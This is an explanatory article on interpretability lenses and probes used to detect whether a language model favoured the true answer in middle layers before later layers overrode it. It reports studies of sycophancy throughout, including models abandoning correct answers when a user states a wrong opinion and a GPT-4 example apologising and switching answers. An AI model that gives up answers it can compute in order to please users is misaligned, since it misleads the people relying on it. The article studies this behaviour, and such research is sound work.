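# Detecting when a language model internally favoured the true answer before later layers overrode it

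## How a language model reaches its next word, layer by layer

A language model is a computer program that takes text and computes how probable each possible next word is. Chatbots write their replies by repeating that computation, adding a word or part of a word each time. The computation passes through a series of layers, often several dozen, and a researcher with access to the model's internal numbers can inspect the unfinished prediction after any layer. This is most useful when the final prediction is wrong, because a model sometimes gives a wrong answer even though it can produce the right one.

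*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A model correctly answers a four-choice science question with (D), helium. The researchers then add the user's remark "I believe the answer is (B)", which contains no fact or argument, and the model picks (B), hydrogen. We call the first version the neutral prompt, the second the pressured prompt, and hydrogen the rival answer. The model's answer alone doesn't show whether helium was ever ahead inside the network on the pressured prompt. The middle layers may have favoured helium before later layers shifted the result to hydrogen, or the user's remark may have changed the computation so early that helium never led.

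Such reversals are common, but the measured rate depends on which questions are counted. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, took questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for testing models, and stated a randomly chosen wrong option as the user's opinion. Seven models of similar, modest size agreed with the wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. That rate includes questions the models would have missed anyway. Chen and colleagues kept only questions that a model answered correctly both before and after they swapped the letters or texts of the options. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, abandoned the correct answer on 32.8% of those questions in response to at least one of the three possible wrong opinions. The lower figure is more relevant to the helium puzzle because a model can override only an answer it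 was able to produce.

### Tokens, layers and a running total

Most language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. One version predicts each piece of text only from the pieces before it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this version as the standard architecture behind OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, though it notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the designs of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Experiments in this field mostly use smaller models with public weights, because researchers have to read and change numbers inside the model while it runs. Chen and colleagues used models of seven to nine billion parameters and left open whether larger ones behave the same way.

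A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to nostalgebraist's blog post *interpreting GPT* (2020). The model looks up a list of numbers for each token, 1,600 of them in the largest GPT-2. Researchers call the list at each position in the text the hidden state at that position. Each of that model's 48 layers takes in a hidden state and passes on another of the same length.

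How a layer changes the hidden state matters a good deal for the helium question. It adds to it. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the step as

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state entering layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is whatever that layer computes from it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream: at any height it is the sum of the original token's numbers and the output of every layer so far. Once a layer has added something, it stays in the total unless a later layer adds its negative. An early contribution towards helium therefore does not fade away when a later layer contributes towards hydrogen. The later layer has to outweigh it or cancel it.

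Attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) both add to the hidden state at each position. Attention heads carry information between positions. Each head computes how much weight to give every earlier position, takes a weighted mixture of the hidden states there, transforms it and adds the result to the current position. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 1,024 heads across 32 layers. An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential interpretation of the MLP as a kind of memory, in which the first matrix detects patterns in the hidden state and the second supplies what to add when a pattern is present.

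Only attention moves information from one token position to another. In the pressured prompt, the user's remark comes several tokens before the answer, so it can affect the answer only if some attention head carries information from it forward. Experimenters can therefore look for the remark's influence in the attention heads.

### From the last hidden state to a choice

After the last layer the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by the unembedding matrix, which turns it into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. They can be any size, positive or negative, and a function called softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to one:

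$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. Chen and colleagues ended both of their prompts with an unfinished reply, "I believe the answer is (", so that the next token had to be the answer's letter. The hidden state at a single position then determines the choice between helium and hydrogen. For questions without lettered options, the researchers compared the first token of the right answer with the first token of the wrong one, and dropped any question where the two were identical.

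To compare two answers it helps to ignore the rest of the vocabulary. Dividing one softmax probability by another cancels the long sum underneath, which leaves

$$\log\frac{p_a}{p_b} = z_a - z_b$$

The left side is the log-odds of answer $a$ over answer $b$, and the right side is the difference between their logits. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses the same identity to measure a model's confidence in one name over another.

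As an invented example, suppose the logits are 5 for D, 3 for B, and 1 for both A and C. Considering just these four letters, D has a probability of about 85% and B about 12%. The log-odds of D over B are 2, so D is about 7.4 times as probable as B. If a few further layers then add 3 to B's logit and leave the others unchanged, the log-odds fall to −1, B rises to about 72%, and D drops to about 27%. D's logit still includes the contribution from earlier layers, but B's logit is now higher.

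Log-odds are better than probabilities for tracking how a model favours one answer over another from layer to layer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. Log-odds change more consistently because the hidden state is a sum. If an attention head adds one unit in favour of one answer over another, the log-odds between them move by about one unit, whatever the other layers have done. The change is approximate because the model rescales the hidden state just before the unembedding.

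The same multiplication can also be applied to a hidden state from a middle layer. A lens is a method that uses this to turn that state into a provisional prediction.

### Every layer runs

A standard transformer runs every layer for each token it produces, even if one answer already leads at an earlier layer. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026), a paper on efficiency, notes that a model with 28 layers normally runs all 28 for each token. Much of that work may be redundant. *TIDE* (2026), another efficiency paper, reports that for a large share of tokens the hidden state is nearly identical to its final value well before the last layer, and the remaining layers barely change the output.

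Engineers have proposed modifying the ordinary design with "early exit" schemes that skip the upper layers once the next token seems settled. These schemes are difficult to add, partly because deciding when the token is settled takes computation. Later tokens also use the hidden states of earlier ones at every layer, so any states missing from skipped layers must be supplied some other way.

The phrase "the model reached the answer at layer 20" can therefore mislead. An answer may have had the highest score at layer 20, but nothing in the network marks this, and the later layers make their additions regardless. Those additions might raise the answer's score, lower it or leave it unchanged.

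A layer "favours" helium if helium scores higher than its rival in the prediction read out at that layer. The word refers only to these scores and doesn't imply that the model has experiences, or that it wants to deceive if a later layer reverses their order. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist similarly put quotation marks around "believes" when describing the model's prediction after each step.

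### The prompts and the tools

Misleading prompts come in two main forms. A few-shot prompt places several worked examples before the real question. It might show three film reviews, each followed by the word "positive" or "negative", and then a fourth without a label, which the model supplies by continuing the pattern. If the example labels are false, the pattern favours a false label for the fourth review, while the review itself still supports the true one.

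The other form relies on sycophancy, which *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) defines as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. In one of the paper's conversations, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020. The user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the model apologised and switched to India. Unlike the user in the helium example, this user named no alternative. Models from that period also became less accurate when the user suggested a wrong answer but said they were really not sure, with accuracy falling by up to 27% for LLaMA 2, the worst affected.

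Calling this behaviour sycophancy implies a motive that the behaviour alone does not establish. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models often shift towards a claim in the prompt whether or not it is presented as the user's belief, and that when an apparently reliable source contradicts the user, they more often side with the source. Some apparent flattery may therefore come from a general tendency to treat the prompt's contents as information. If so, models may follow a mistaken user and false film labels for partly the same reason, though the paper leaves open whether they are also accommodating the user.

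Researchers use three tools to find out what a hidden state contains and what it does. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on hidden states. For example, one can collect a model's hidden states for positive and negative sentences, train a probe to tell them apart, and test it on new sentences. Success shows that the hidden states contain the information, but Ferrando and colleagues stress that it doesn't show the model uses that information to make its prediction. A probe can also score above chance because some labels are more frequent than others, so Chen and colleagues retrained each probe twenty times on shuffled labels to measure how well it would score when the labels had no real relation to the hidden states.

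Ablation means removing a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero, and observing how the output changes. When Chen and colleagues removed single attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one such removal restored the right answer on 44% of the questions that the user's opinion had flipped. Zeroing is imprecise, however, because a head may do several jobs and zeroing it removes them all.

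Activation patching is more selective. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs of the model. The first processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the internal values. The second processes "The Colosseum is in". The third repeats the second but overwrites one component with its saved value from the first. If the output moves from Rome towards Paris, that component carried information that affects the choice. In the helium case, this means copying part of the neutral run into the pressured run and checking whether the answer returns to helium.

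The direction of copying affects what the result means. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that restoring a good answer in a corrupted run shows that the copied part was sufficient, while breaking a good answer by copying from the corrupted run shows that the part was necessary, and neither result implies the other. They also warn of a false positive that matters for sycophancy. The wrong answer already has a high probability under the pressured prompt, so a patch that merely damages the network will flatten the prediction, making the wrong answer less likely and improving the log-odds of the true one. This can look as if the patch restored the true answer. Checking each answer's logit separately helps to catch this error.

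### Did the truth lead, and can a theory of decisions help to tell?

To resolve the helium puzzle, we need to measure whether the log-odds of the true answer, helium, over hydrogen were positive at some layer of the pressured run before they ended up negative. The final output can't settle this, and neither can the neutral run, which shows only that the model can reach helium when nobody has mentioned hydrogen. Chen and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct all four answer letters stayed near the chance level of 25% up to layer 16, so any lead that a lens could show in that model would have to arise in roughly the upper half of its layers.

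A second question is whether evidence-accumulation models, which psychologists and neuroscientists use to describe how a decision builds up over time, can help distinguish a true answer that led before being overtaken from one that never led. They may help because they are designed to separate influences such as an initial leaning and a steady push. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that whether a model gives up its answer depends on both how strongly the user's suggestion pulls on it and how firm the answer was beforehand, and a simple count of changed answers mixes the two together. However, many accumulation models assume that the process stops once the evidence reaches a set level, whereas a transformer has no such level and stops at its last layer.

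## Reading a prediction out of a middle layer: the logit lens and the tuned lens

The simplest way to get a prediction from a middle layer is to pretend that the layers above it add nothing. Since the hidden state is a running total, its final value is the state at any earlier layer plus whatever the later layers add. Belrose and colleagues accordingly write the model's output logits as

$$\text{logits} = \mathrm{Norm}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{\ell'=\ell}^{L} F_{\ell'}(h_{\ell'})\Big]\,W_U$$

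where $L$ is the last layer, $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and Norm is the rescaling just before it. Setting the sum to zero leaves the logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT*:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{Norm}[h_\ell]\,W_U$$

The logit lens needs no training and gives a logit for every token at every layer. Subtracting the rival answer's logit from the true answer's gives the margin at that layer, which is positive when the true answer has the higher logit. The margins from the first layer to the last form the trajectory for that prompt. For the helium question, the trajectory shows whether D had a higher logit than B at any layer on the pressured prompt.

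In models such as Llama, the rescaling divides the hidden state by its overall size and multiplies each number by a fixed weight. The division can change the margin's size but not its sign. Comparing margin sizes across layers is less reliable, because hidden states usually grow with depth, so the same contribution moves the margin less in later layers.

The logit lens isn't guaranteed to work, because a model could rotate its hidden state at every layer and undo the rotation before the end. Its outputs would be the same, but applying the unembedding matrix to the middle states would produce nonsense. *interpreting GPT* gives two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each layer only adds to its input, so the easiest thing to learn is to leave the existing directions alone. Training also penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few large ones.

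In GPT-2 the readouts often start as nonsense, then become words of the right kind, and then good guesses at the next token. In one exception, a test passage used by nostalgebraist contains the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeats "when people say". The model correctly predicts "plasma" the second time, but the word ranks low until the last few layers, although the information needed to copy it must have been somewhere in the network before then. A low-ranking answer can therefore be one the model is about to produce, and nostalgebraist warned that the lens shows only part of what is going on.

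### Faults in the logit lens

The logit lens hardly works on some models. Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. The method also did badly on BLOOM and OPT 125M, the smallest OPT model, where the top-ranked token in more than half the layers was often the last token the model had read.

The logit lens is also biased towards some tokens. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over a large body of text, once using the lens and once using the model's final output. They compared the two averages using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. The divergence was about 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By comparison, the divergence between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different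 size, was 0.0068 bits.

Belrose and colleagues argue that a readout this biased can't be treated as a belief changing in response to evidence, because rational beliefs shouldn't drift in a direction that others can predict. Suppose a forecaster's estimate of the chance of rain on Friday reliably rises between Monday and Thursday. Anyone who notices the pattern can expect to profit by betting on rain on Monday, and a rational forecaster would already have raised Monday's estimate. The logit lens has the same flaw, since someone who knows which tokens it underrates at layer 20 can expect their probabilities to rise in later layers.

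The same fault can create a false reversal. If the lens underrates the token "B" by two units relative to "D" at layer 20 on every prompt, D could seem to lead in the middle layers and lose at the end without any later layer acting specifically on hydrogen. A fall caused by a constant bias will also appear in the neutral prompt's trajectory, so subtracting one trajectory from the other removes it. Subtraction doesn't help if the bias depends on the user's remark.

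Another problem is that directions in the hidden state change meaning with depth. Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance of hidden states, meaning which numbers vary and which vary together, across the layers of Pythia 12B. The further apart two layers were, the less similar their covariances. The last layer often differed sharply from those just before it, so the unembedding matrix may decode earlier states incorrectly. An answer can then seem to emerge late because the logit lens couldn't decode it sooner. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) gives an example from layer 27 of a Qwen model. The paper's measure of how accessible the answers to geography questions were gave 0.002 with the logit lens and 0.576 with a trained lens.

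### The tuned lens

The trained lens in that comparison was a tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues built by correcting the logit lens in two steps. Later layers may contribute something far from zero on average, so they first replaced the missing sum with a constant $b_\ell$ learned for each layer. They then added a matrix $A_\ell$ to translate directions at layer $\ell$ into the directions that the last layer uses:

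$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

A matrix plus a constant is an affine map. It can rotate, stretch and shift the hidden state but can't carry out the nonlinear steps of a real layer. Belrose and colleagues kept the model fixed and chose the map to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{KL}\big(p_{\text{final}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell))\big)\Big]$$

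where $p_{\text{final}}$ is the model's own final distribution for text $x$. The target is what the model will predict, whether or not that is correct, so training gives the lens no reason to pick up facts that the model itself ignores. Each map began as the identity, which makes the untrained tuned lens the same as the logit lens. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, mostly on text like the model's own training data, and a full set of lenses took under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

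The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens, and its predictions were closer to the final output at every depth. It gave usable trajectories for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Lenses trained on a base model also worked on a fine-tuned version of it. Belrose and colleagues tested a lens trained on LLaMA 13B on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from LLaMA, and it did about as well on conversations as a lens trained on Vicuna itself. This is useful for research on sycophancy, which mostly studies chat models.

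A probe can predict an output from features that the model never uses, so Belrose and colleagues ran two causal tests. For the first, they searched a layer of Pythia 410M for the directions whose removal most changed the tuned lens's prediction. They then removed these directions from the model's hidden state and measured the change in its final output. The directions ranked in much the same order by either effect, with a Spearman correlation of 0.89 at layer 18, where 1 is perfect agreement. No direction had a large effect on the lens's prediction but only a small effect on the model's output.

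The second test checked whether changing a layer's activations affects the lens and the model in the same way. At each layer of Pythia 160M, the researchers took the ten directions that mattered most to the lens and replaced their values with those from an unrelated text. They then compared the shift in the lens's prediction with the shift in the model's final output. The two shifts agreed more at deeper layers, and somewhat more for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

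These are good reasons to think the tuned lens reads directions that affect the output. They don't show that the lens's top answer at layer 18 is the one the model favours at that layer, because a lens that only predicted the final answer would also rely on those directions. The texts were also ordinary, with no mistaken user or false examples.

The uncorrected logit lens works better than the tuned lens for some purposes. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* tested how well each lens predicts the best layer for steering Gemma-2-2B, which means adding a vector to the hidden state to change the model's answer. The logit lens identified the best layer, or nearly the best, for four of five kinds of question, while the tuned lens did so only for geography. For arithmetic, the layer predicted by the tuned lens was two away from the best, and steering there was slightly counterproductive.

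### How a tuned lens can learn the override

The *Tuned Lens* software documentation describes the lens's readout as "the best prediction that can be made from the model's intermediate representations". This is a serious problem for detecting an override, because the best prediction at layer 18 reflects what layers 19 and up usually do.

An invented example shows how the problem arises. Suppose that at layer 18 the hidden state contains evidence for helium worth 2 units of margin, plus a separate signal $u$ that is 1 if the user has suggested hydrogen and 0 otherwise. The later layers turn that signal into a push of 3 units towards hydrogen. The final margin is then

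$$m_{\text{final}} = 2 - 3u$$

which is 2 on the neutral prompt and −1 on the pressured one. The logit lens at layer 18 shows 2 in both cases, since nothing has yet acted on the signal. Now train a tuned lens on a mixture of neutral and pressured prompts. Its target is the final output, so it does best by giving $u$ a weight of −3. It will then show −1 at layer 18 on the pressured prompt, before any layer has pushed towards hydrogen. The trajectory is negative from there on, and helium seems never to have led.

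The lens in this example does what it was trained to do. Restricting it to affine maps doesn't help, since $2 - 3u$ is already affine. The choice of training text matters more. Quiz questions from mistaken users are rare in general web text, so learning the weight of −3 would do little to reduce the loss of a lens trained there, and its output would be close to 2.

This also limits the argument about rational beliefs. An override is a predictable change, because anyone who knows that the user has named a wrong answer can expect the margin to fall. A lens that satisfied the no-predictable-drift rule on pressured prompts would have built that fall into its earlier readings. Low bias is therefore desirable on general text, but on misleading prompts it may mean that the lens's readings no longer show the fall the experimenter was looking for.

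There is some evidence that this happens. *Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026) studied cases in which models briefly favour a wrong answer in the middle layers. The effect looked smaller through a tuned lens trained on the same kind of prompt, and reappeared with one trained on general text. Deng concludes that the first lens had learned the effect. Another possibility is that the second lens was inaccurate on prompts unlike its training text, which would make part of the effect it showed an error. Comparing the lenses can't distinguish these explanations, so an experimenter also has to intervene on the hidden states.

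Even general text doesn't fully prevent the problem. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compared lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. One prompt required the model to work out "Mars" in order to answer "red". The logit lens showed Mars and then red in the upper layers. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onwards, with Mars lower down if it appeared at all. The paper also found that in roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and nearly all of its advantage over the logit lens came from the constant $b_\ell$, which is the same for every prompt. If that holds in other models, an early lead for helium in a tuned lens may reflect a general preference for one token over another and have little to do with the question.

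This gives some reason for caution about a result in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026), which trained lenses of this kind on eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with one to 32 billion parameters. In the two 32-billion-parameter models it plots, the token the model eventually chose already ranked first at about 20% of positions from layer 1, where the logit lens found almost nothing. The paper concludes that predictive information is present from the start in a form the logit lens can't decode. That may well be right for ordinary text, where the current word often gives away the next one, but it doesn't follow that the answer to a science question is available at layer 1.

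### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues proposed a lens that isn't trained to match the output. They measure how a tiny change in the hidden state at layer $\ell$ would change the final hidden state, at the same position and at later ones, and average the result over a thousand prompts of general text:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t' \ge t$$

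The matrix of derivatives is called a Jacobian, hence the name Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It computes its readout by applying softmax to $\mathrm{Norm}[J_\ell h_\ell]\,W_U$. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the three lenses on six sets of prompts in which the model had to compute a known intermediate idea, such as Mars, that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens recovered the idea most reliably on all six sets, and the tuned lens came last overall. On questions that needed several steps, removing the J-lens's direction for the idea changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's or the tuned lens's direction. The order was reversed for predicting the next token, and the J-lens did worse than the logit lens through most of the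 network. The researchers count this as a good sign, because the J-lens isn't meant to anticipate the output.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, argues that a regression of final states on middle states captures correlations. It therefore picks up whatever tends to follow from an idea, including computation that later layers have yet to do. The J-lens instead uses a Jacobian, which measures the effect of a nudge too small to trigger most of that computation. This argument is plausible, but it depends on the later computation being nonlinear. In the invented example above, a nudge to $u$ lowers the final margin by three times its size, so a Jacobian averaged over pressured prompts would also contain the override. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) points out that if the hidden states followed a Gaussian distribution, the averaged Jacobian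 and the best least-squares affine fit would be the same. Some of the J-lens's protection against picking up the override therefore comes from fitting it on general text, which an experimenter can also do with a tuned lens.

One drawback of using the J-lens to measure a margin is that it averages over later positions, so it shows which words a hidden state disposes the model to say now or later. "Helium" might rank highly because the model is about to explain why the answer isn't helium. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses the method but cautions that its readouts don't directly measure the next-token distribution or show that the model uses the information. According to the commissioned review, versions restricted to the current position beat the logit lens only modestly in Gurnee and colleagues' tests, and most of the improvement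 came from including later positions. The J-lens also handles only single tokens and is most informative between roughly 38% and 92% of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

Replications of the J-lens have had mixed results. The commissioned review reproduced the main claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. A LessWrong post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, found the J-lens worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers it tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The method may work better in larger models, or the GPT-2 test may have favoured lenses that predict the next token well, which the J-lens is known to do poorly. For the helium question, the J-lens is more useful as a second check on whether the model represented helium at all than as a replacement for the margin.

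### Letters and the answers they stand for

Any of these lenses can mislead if the experimenter tracks the wrong token. To answer the helium question with a letter, a model must first link the answer it favours to that answer's letter, a step researchers call symbol binding. Before that step, the score for "D" doesn't show whether the model favours the answer labelled D.

In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tested which layers determine the answer letter in Olmo 7B Instruct, an open model with 32 layers. They took questions that the model answered correctly and moved the right option to a different letter, keeping only cases where the model was still correct. They then used activation patching, copying the state at the final position from one version into the other, one layer at a time, to see when the predicted letter switched. On a simple task that only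 required finding the letter beside a colour named in the prompt, copying the state at any layer before 24 didn't change the predicted letter. Copying it at layer 24 did, and a single attention head was responsible for most of the effect. Layer 24 also had the largest effect on HellaSwag, a harder test of choosing sentence endings, with a small contribution from the two layers before it.

In the logit lens, the chosen letter rose mainly at layers 26 and 29, but the model had selected it a few layers before the lens showed it clearly. A fall in the margin at layer 29 may therefore reflect a selection made at layer 24, so the layer where the margin crosses zero is a poor guide to where the override happened.

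Models also favour some answer letters over others. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 1.5B favoured "A" at layer 20 whatever the right answer was. If the correct option is A, this would look exactly like the model favouring the true answer at that layer. When they labelled the options Q, Z, R and X, both the Olmo and Qwen models first gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt, and then switched abruptly to Q, Z, R and X, at layer 29 in Olmo and layer 23 in Qwen.

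Placing the correct answer at each letter in turn and averaging the margins removes a constant preference of this kind. Using a margin also cancels changes that affect every letter's score equally. In Olmo, the MLPs in the later layers raised the scores of all four letters together, while attention heads produced most of the differences between them.

An experimenter can instead track the words "helium" and "hydrogen". This avoids having to wait for the model to link each answer to its letter, and Deng found mid-layer effects about five times as large with whole answer phrases as with letters. However, both words are already in the prompt, and the user's remark may make one of them more prominent without making it the model's answer. A lead for "helium" also suggests only that the model favoured that answer, while a lead for "D" is needed to show that it was on course to give it.

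### Correct answers that never show up

For questions without answer options, the opposite worry is that a lens might miss the truth almost every time. In *MechLens*, Gao (2026) recorded the earliest layer at which the first token of the correct answer entered the logit lens's top ten, using the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Across five model families, the share of correct answers that did not enter the top ten before the last layer ranged from 26.8% (Mistral-7B) to 93.4% (Pythia-6.9B). For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 85.9% with the logit lens and 85.7% with a tuned lens. Gao concludes that factual knowledge stays implicit in the hidden state and then "crystallizes" abruptly at the end.

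The numbers are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they seem. Gao assigns the last layer both to answers that first reach the top ten there and to answers that never reach the top ten. These were base models without chat training, and Qwen2.5-7B chose the correct option on only 22% of the questions in their multiple-choice form. Many of the "late" answers may therefore be ones the model never produced.

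In Gao's control experiment, a sentiment task, only 0.5% of answers were late for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.0% for Mistral-7B, which Gao takes as evidence that lateness is specific to facts. For Pythia-6.9B and Gemma-7B, the figure was 100%. Gao reasonably excludes those two because they can't do the task without examples, but their results show that the measure counts a missing answer as a late one. Pythia and Gemma also have the two highest rates on the factual questions.

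The agreement between the two lenses is weaker evidence than the gap of 0.2 points suggests. They gave the same layer for 74.9% of the questions, but if each had picked its late questions at random, at rates of 85.9% and 85.7%, both would have marked about 73.6% of the questions as late. The lenses therefore hardly agree on which answers are late, even though they agree on how many. The averages also suggest disagreement, since they imply that the early answers appeared at around layer 23 on the logit lens and around layer 8 on the tuned lens. Gao trained the tuned lens on only 2,000 samples of Wikipedia text, and it may have been picking up common opening words.

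The study follows only the first token of the answer, which is a problem throughout. If the reference answer is a sentence beginning "The" or "No", that token's rank is weak evidence of whether the model knows the fact, and a model that knows it might start its sentence differently. Gao checked 100 questions and found that later tokens emerged within half a layer of the first on average. This check addresses answers that are several tokens long, but not those that could be worded in several ways.

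*Darkness Visible* (2026) gives a clearer count by separating out the cases where the correct next token never ranked top at any layer. It applies a tuned lens to about 205,000 tokens of text in a twelve-layer model. The correct token never ranked top in 53% of cases, ranked top at some layer in 47%, and still ranked top at the last layer in only 39%. The model therefore had the correct token on top at some earlier layer but not at the end in about 8% of all cases. Because this was running text that the study had not set up to mislead the model, any claim that later layers overrode a true answer has to show a rate above this background.

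Gao's result still shows that, in base models, the first word of a reference answer is rarely near the top of the logit lens before the last layer. Not seeing the answer lead in an earlier layer is therefore poor evidence that the model lacked it. The rate also depends heavily on the model, and it fell from 85.9% to 37.3% in a pilot with the chat-trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Counting only questions that the model answers correctly under the neutral prompt would separate answers that appear late from answers the model doesn't have.

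## What it means for a true answer to be favoured and then overridden

Researchers use "override" for several different findings, only one of which involves the true answer ranking first at an earlier layer and later falling below another answer.

### Four cases

An *overtaken answer* is a true answer that leads at some middle layer but loses by the last layer. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave Llama-3.2-1B, a 16-layer model, eight worked examples all labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. Through the logit lens, "dog" scored above "cat" for almost every test description at layers 9 to 11, but for none by layer 14.

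A *pre-empted answer* is one that the model gives under the neutral prompt but never ranks first under the pressured one. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, no answer letter stands out up to layer 16. Chen and colleagues found that the correct letter then rose sharply in the neutral run, while the user's wrong letter rose sharply in the pressured run. On average, then, the correct answer had no lead for the later layers to overturn in the pressured run. *When Truth Is Overridden*, by Wang and colleagues, reports something similar in the same model, which under the user's opinion "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer".

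*Hidden knowledge* is information about the truth that a trained probe can find in the hidden state even though the true answer doesn't lead in any lens readout. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studied questions that ask a model to count characters, with nothing misleading in the prompt. Probes could read the correct count from the hidden state, but the logit lens mostly showed wrong counts gaining at its expense. The paper describes this as later layers overriding a correct signal. But its lens curve averages about 100 questions that varied a lot, so it can't establish that the correct count ever led on any of them.

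*Late correction* is the opposite reversal, in which a model favours a wrong answer in its middle layers and the true one by the end. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, asked models for capitals that are not the largest city, such as Springfield in Illinois. On these questions, OLMo-2 13B on average favoured the larger city (Chicago, for Illinois) in its middle layers and the capital in its later ones.

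The phrase "favoured the truth, then overrode it" fits only an overtaken answer, meaning a true answer that leads at one layer and loses that lead at a later layer in the same run. Calling an answer pre-empted means comparing two runs and claiming that the model would have answered correctly if the user had kept quiet. A juror who favoured acquittal and was talked out of it differs from one who never considered acquittal because of a rumour heard before the trial, even if they cast the same vote.

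A probe may find the truth in a run where the true answer was pre-empted and never led, so evidence of hidden knowledge isn't enough to show that the model favoured the true answer and then overrode it. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found that the same attention heads carry a signal of falsehood both when a model judges an isolated claim and when a user presses it to agree. This is evidence that the information is present under pressure, but the true answer could still have been behind another answer at every layer.

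*Not Just RLHF* (2026) trained probes to pick the correct option out of four on ordinary prompts, then applied them unchanged to prompts with simulated peer pressure. In the most effective condition, the accuracy of the last layer's probe fell to 0.5%, far below the 25% or so expected if it had merely lost the information. The probe had probably learned to detect the answer the model was about to give, which is usually correct on ordinary prompts. A probe for hidden knowledge therefore needs testing on questions where the model's answer differs from the truth.

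### What has to be true

To say that a model favoured the truth on a pressured prompt and then overrode it, a researcher has to establish three premises:

1. The lens reading at a middle layer matches what the network favours at that layer.
2. The true answer led there on this very prompt.
3. Later layers displaced it because of the misleading content, and were not just finishing an incomplete computation.

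The first premise holds only if a state that the lens decodes as "helium" also pushes the rest of the network towards helium. Testing this requires an intervention, not just a lens reading.

One option is to change the state along the direction that the lens reads. *MicroLens* (2026) reports that pushing the state along the logit lens's direction for a chosen answer made that answer the top prediction on at least 90% of items in every task. For capital cities this worked from layer 7 onwards, so these directions can affect the output well before the last layer. But a deliberate push can be much larger than the differences that arise naturally, so the result doesn't show that an unforced margin of 0.3 at layer 7 amounts to a preference.

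Deng's test copies a middle-layer state, unchanged, into a neutral context and checks which answer the model produces there. For the helium question, the new context would not contain the user's remark, so later attention heads couldn't take anything more from it. The test can give a very different result from the logit lens. In Llama-3-8B, Deng's measure of the wrong answer's mid-layer lead was 0.72 with the logit lens and 0.023 with transplanted states. Deng used only the transplants to compare model families.

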